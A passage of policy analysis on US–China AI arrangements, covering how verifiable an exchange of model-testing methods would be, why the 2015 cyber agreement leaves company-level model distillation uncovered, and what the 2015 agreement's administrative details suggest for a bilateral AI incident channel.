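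An exchange of testing methods is easier to monitor than either promise. If Chinese officials agree to describe how they handle failed tests but then send nothing, the Americans will know at once. They will find it harder to tell whether a description leaves out the embarrassing parts, although specialists who run similar tests should notice some gaps.

The 2015 cyber agreement would not settle the current dispute over distillation, because it binds governments and does not cover companies that act alone. A company can also collect answers from another company's model through ordinary accounts, which breaks the provider's terms but may not count as theft. If the two governments want a rule on distillation, they will have to write a new one.

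The administrative part of the 2015 agreement is worth copying for the AI incident channel. It named the agencies on each side, set a date for the first meeting, which the governments kept, and required officials to review how well they had responded to each other. The two governments have published no comparable details about the channel they agreed on in September 2026. A twice-yearly review of response times would show whether the channel worked before either side needed it in an emergency. But a new administration can easily let such meetings lapse, as happened with the cyber talks.
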